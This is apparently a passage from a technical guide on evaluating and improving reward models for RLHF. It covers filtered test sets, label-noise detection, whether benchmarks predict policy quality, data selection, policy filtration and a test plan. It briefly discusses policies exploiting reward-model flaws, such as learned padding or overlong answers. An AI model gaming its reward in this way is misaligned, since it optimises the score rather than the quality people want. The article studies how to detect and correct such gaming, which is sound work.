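The best of 24 reward models, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly. It put the right response first among four in 49.2% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. A 235-billion-parameter language model, prompted to rank all four, did about as well (49.3%).

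The benchmark also includes two paraphrases of every prompt. The Skywork model gave the same complete ranking for all three versions only 58% of the time, and the large language model did so 16% of the time. Rewording a prompt without changing the request can therefore change which response a policy learns to produce.

The results also support the earlier comparison with DPO. The Tulu project's explicit reward model was 62.7% accurate, compared with 55.4% for its DPO model built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base.

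A developer who filtered the benchmark with its best reward model would reject about 30% of the pairs, even though every label is correct by construction. The benchmark may differ from real use, because language models wrote all its prompts and responses, and real users often leave their preferences unstated. Zhou and Li also didn't train policies against the reward models, so the effect of a higher score on a policy is unknown.

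### Why accuracy looks higher on a filtered test set

Developers often filter a dataset before splitting it into training and test pairs, which removes hard cases from the test set too. Suppose hard pairs make up 40% of cases in deployment, but a dataset contains 8,000 clear pairs and 2,000 hard ones. If the filter keeps 90% of the clear pairs and only 30% of the hard ones, hard pairs fall from 20% of the data to about 8%.

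Suppose also that a reward model trained on all the data is 85% accurate on clear pairs and 65% on hard ones, while one trained on the filtered data is 88% accurate on clear pairs and 55% on hard ones.

| Test set | Share of hard pairs | Trained on all data | Trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered held-out pairs | 8% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Unfiltered held-out pairs | 20% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
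| Deployment pairs | 40% | 77.0% | 74.8% |

The filtered test overstates the second model's deployment accuracy by almost 11 points and ranks the wrong model higher. Even the unfiltered held-out pairs produce the wrong ranking here, because they contain too few hard cases.

If the developer knows the probability $k$ that the filter kept each pair, weighting the surviving test pairs by $1/k$ corrects part of the error. In the example, this restores the original mix of 80% clear and 20% hard pairs. But it can't recover a kind of pair that the filter always removes, and it doesn't make the test mix match the deployment mix.

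Using a model's verdicts to filter a test set can also inflate the scores of reward models that make similar mistakes. Suppose all the labels are right, but a committee of reward models disagrees with 20% of them, and the developer removes those pairs. A new reward model is also 80% accurate on the full test set, and half of its mistakes are on pairs the committee got wrong. Removing those pairs raises its measured accuracy to 87.5%. If it had made exactly the same mistakes as the committee, it would have scored 100%.

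The high accuracy that Yeh and colleagues measured on a cleaned test set may partly have come from this effect.

### The detection gap

Even an unfiltered test can miss noise in the training labels. In Wu's experiments on HH-RLHF, flipping 10% of labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. With 8,552 test pairs and an accuracy of about 67%, the 95% margin of error is about 1 point, so a developer looking at one accuracy figure would not notice the drop.

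Comparing two models pair by pair is more sensitive. McNemar's test counts only the pairs that one model ranks correctly and the other ranks incorrectly. At a flip rate of 10%, the two models ranked about 966 test pairs differently, and the model trained on the original labels was right on about 77 more of them than the model trained on flipped labels. If the models were equally good, the difference would typically be about $\sqrt{966}$, or 31. A difference of 77 is therefore fairly strong evidence that the flips reduced accuracy.

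Wu ran this test on 25 pairings of models trained with different seeds. It detected the 10% flips in 64% of pairings and flips of 20% or more in every pairing. A different test that used five models at each flip rate also detected the 10% flips. Wu uses the term "detection gap" for the difference between what these tests reveal and what accuracy reveals.

However, both tests compare a model with others trained on labels known to be cleaner, and a developer with one dataset of unknown quality has no such models for comparison. The developer should also measure how much the results vary between random seeds before attributing a problem to the labels.

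A cheaper check is to have careful annotators relabel a random sample of the training pairs without seeing the original labels. With 400 pairs and a disagreement rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. This check needs no reward model, but the disagreement rate includes ties and sincere differences in taste as well as labelling errors.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict policy quality?

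Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and tested whether its scores predict how useful a reward model is. Its 1,865 prompts cover factuality, mathematics, safety and other areas, and about 70% are previously unreleased and come from real users. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted well how reward models would perform in best-of-N sampling. In the test, a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and 113 reward models each selected among them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selections was 0.87.

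They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO, on prompts from the Tulu preference data. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. The table groups the results by how closely each reward model matched the policy and the prompts.

| Reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, data includes Tulu pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
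| The same, weakened with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very poor reward models but didn't help in choosing among the rest. In the first group, a reward model that scored 49.8 trained as good a policy as one that scored 68.7. The model with the highest score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Without the three weakened models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy quality across the other 14 runs is about −0.7. The correlation is negative because the most accurate models were also the ones built on a different base, so it doesn't mean that accuracy harms a policy.

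Before PPO training, the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the Tulu model's responses, but their scores apparently became less useful as PPO changed the policy. The difference remained when Malik and colleagues also tried a weaker KL penalty. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than use the finished reward model. The experiment included only three Llama-based models, so it's unclear how widely this advice holds.

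Reward models also rank differently on different benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 84.1% and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version scores 78.4%. On RMGAP, the Qwen version scores higher, at 70.0% to the Llama version's 68.0%.

The evidence is weaker still for individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how closely three benchmarks' rankings of reward models match those models' performance in best-of-N and PPO. Its own benchmark predicts best, but the rank correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Correlations for the other two benchmarks range from 0.03 to 0.14. The paper emphasises a different measure, on which its benchmark scores above 0.9 out of 1, but that measure gives most weight to the top of the ranking. A developer choosing among several decent reward models still has to try them on a policy.

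### New labels for the current policy's responses

The most direct way to keep a reward model accurate is to sample responses from the current policy, ask people to compare them, and add their comparisons to the training data. This corrects errors that affect the policy's current responses, such as a preference for padding that the policy has just learned to exploit.

These pairs are also harder to label. If all disagreement came from random errors, the agreement rates in the summarisation project would mean that a fresh label gives about half as much information about its pair as a label on an easy pair. A fresh label can still be more useful, because easy old pairs may not cover the policy's new behaviour, however many there are. At the Skywork team's estimated cost per pair, 2,000 fresh labels would cost between $200 and $1,400.

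Direct measurements of the benefit are hard to find. Lin and colleagues ran repeated rounds of DPO on new responses, but the reward models supplied the labels. Training on those labels can improve a policy without correcting the reward model's errors.

In PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, reward models trained only on Skywork pairs produced policies that averaged 57.0 and 58.5. When the training data also included pairs from the same source as the PPO prompts, the averages were 59.8 to 60.4, although some of these reward models started from a later version of Tulu. Matching the prompt source therefore added perhaps 2 points, about a third of the total gain from PPO. None of the runs used labels on the optimised policy's own responses, so they don't measure how much such labels would help.

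### Fine-tuning on old pairs that resemble new responses

A developer who can't afford new labels can search the existing data for relevant pairs. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, paused PPO training, had the policy answer the prompts in the preference data, and compared its answers with the recorded responses using a model that measures stylistic similarity. They fine-tuned the reward model on the 2,000 closest pairs, resumed PPO, and repeated the process once.

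This method also filters the data, but it selects pairs for their relevance to the current policy, regardless of whether the labels look right. The researchers tested four selection rules using GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) and half of the HH-RLHF dataset. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 1,000 comparisons between each resulting policy and two ordinary PPO policies, one whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random pairs and one whose reward model was trained on 75,000.

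| Pairs selected for similarity to the policy's answer | Win rate against 2,000 random pairs | Win rate against 75,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses similar | 55% | 41% |
| Half by chosen response, half by rejected | 53% | 55% |
| Rejected response similar | 57% | 55% |
| Chosen response similar | 59% | 41% |

These are the results after the second round. After the first, the win rates were 50% to 56% against the small baseline and 36% to 40% against the large one. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 points, so most of the gains over random selection are real but small for these policies. Part of the second-round gain may come from extra data, because by then the reward models had trained on 4,000 selected pairs and the baseline on 2,000.

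It's harder to explain why the rule that did best against the small baseline was among the worst against the large one. Differences between training runs may matter more than the selection rule. In the comparison with 75,000 pairs, the baseline also trained for 56 hours, while each round took about 1.5 hours.

The relevant data changed quickly. Only 51% to 71% of the prompts selected in the first round appeared again in the second, so a developer who selects data to match the starting policy may need to select again after one round of reinforcement learning.

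This method can't supply comparisons that the dataset lacks. If the policy starts writing answers three times longer than any in the data, even the closest old pairs will be far too short. Earlier filtering may also have removed the most relevant pairs, so the discarded data is worth keeping.

### Dropping unreliable scores during reinforcement learning

Policy filtration changes which responses the policy learns from without changing the reward model. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) observed that their reward model's very high and very low scores for code were more reliable than its middle scores. They therefore sampled several responses to each prompt, ranked them by score, and passed only some to PPO.

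The "best-worst" rule gives PPO the top or the bottom response with equal probability. The "best-random" rule gives it the top response half the time and otherwise one of the others at random. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that a policy based on a 6.7-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
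| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, several responses, no filter | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Best response only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Best-random beat the fairest baseline, PPO with several responses and no filter, by 2.7, 0.9 and 3.2 points, or about four, three and five more problems solved. The abstract reports larger gains of 7.9% on HumanEval and 10.0% on LeetCode, but these match relative improvements over other methods. Training only on the top response worked badly, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO also needs bad examples.

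Tests on school mathematics raise doubts about whether removing noise explains the gains. With a learned reward model, best-random beat PPO with one response by 2.1 points on one benchmark and 2.8 on another. When a program checked responses against an answer key instead, best-random still gained 1.7 and 0.4 points. Filtering out unreliable scores can't help much when the rewards come from an answer key, so most of the gain on the first benchmark probably came from something else, such as sampling several responses. In a wider test on eight kinds of task, filtering improved results on six by 1.0 to 2.3 points but made almost no difference on code or science problems.

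To choose a filtering rule, the team measured how well a straight line through the scores predicted correctness. The R² was 0.886 without filtering, 0.922 for best-random and 0.952 for best-worst, with similar results for policies later in training. They calculated these figures from averages over groups of responses with similar scores, so a single response's score predicts correctness much less accurately than a group's average does.

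Policy filtration depends on high scores being reliable. They were reliable for code, where tests can confirm this, but overoptimisation in open-ended tasks involves bad responses that score highly. If a reward model overrates long answers, both filtering rules will keep the longest ones. A developer should therefore check the top-scoring responses with fresh human labels before using policy filtration on open-ended tasks.

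### A test plan

To test a filter, a developer should set aside a random sample of deployment prompts before filtering anything, then train three reward models:

1. one on all the preference pairs
2. one on the filtered pairs
3. one on a random subset of the same size as the filtered set

All three models should start from the same base model as the policy and use several random seeds. The random subset controls for the smaller dataset. Saving a version of the first model after the same number of training updates as the other two also helps control for training length.

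Next, the developer optimises a policy against each reward model and pools responses to the reserved prompts from all three policies and the starting policy. The pool includes all of them because each reward model's errors appear mostly in the responses of the policy trained against it. Several annotators compare random pairs from the pool without knowing which policy produced each response. They can answer that both are equally good or both are bad, and the developer keeps every vote, even when annotators disagree.

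The test sample must be large enough to detect differences in accuracy between reward models. If two models rank 15% of pairs differently, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% probability takes about 2,900 pairs, while a 5-point difference takes about 470. Random errors in 15% of the test labels would shrink a 2-point difference to 1.4 points and roughly double the number of pairs needed, to about 6,000. Taking the majority of several votes on each pair reduces these errors where one response really is better.

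The accuracies then suggest what the filter did:

| Result on unfiltered deployment pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Filtered data beats both alternatives | The removed pairs did harm |
| Filtered and random subsets are equal, and both beat all data | Less training helped, and the choice of pairs did not |
| Filtered data beats the random subset but not all data | The filter kept better pairs than chance, but the loss of data cancelled the benefit |
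| Filtered data loses to the random subset | The filter removed useful pairs |

Average accuracy can hide opposite effects, so the developer should report accuracy separately for clear and contested pairs, for pairs where the longer or the shorter response won, and for each policy's responses. The developer can also compare the model's predicted probabilities with the annotators' vote shares to see whether the filter has made the model overconfident on pairs where annotators disagree.

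Finally, people should compare the trained policies directly, since reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. They should also compare each reward model's top choice among 16 responses from the current policy with one picked at random from the same 16. If they no longer prefer the top choice, the developer should stop optimising and collect new labels, even if the reward is still rising.
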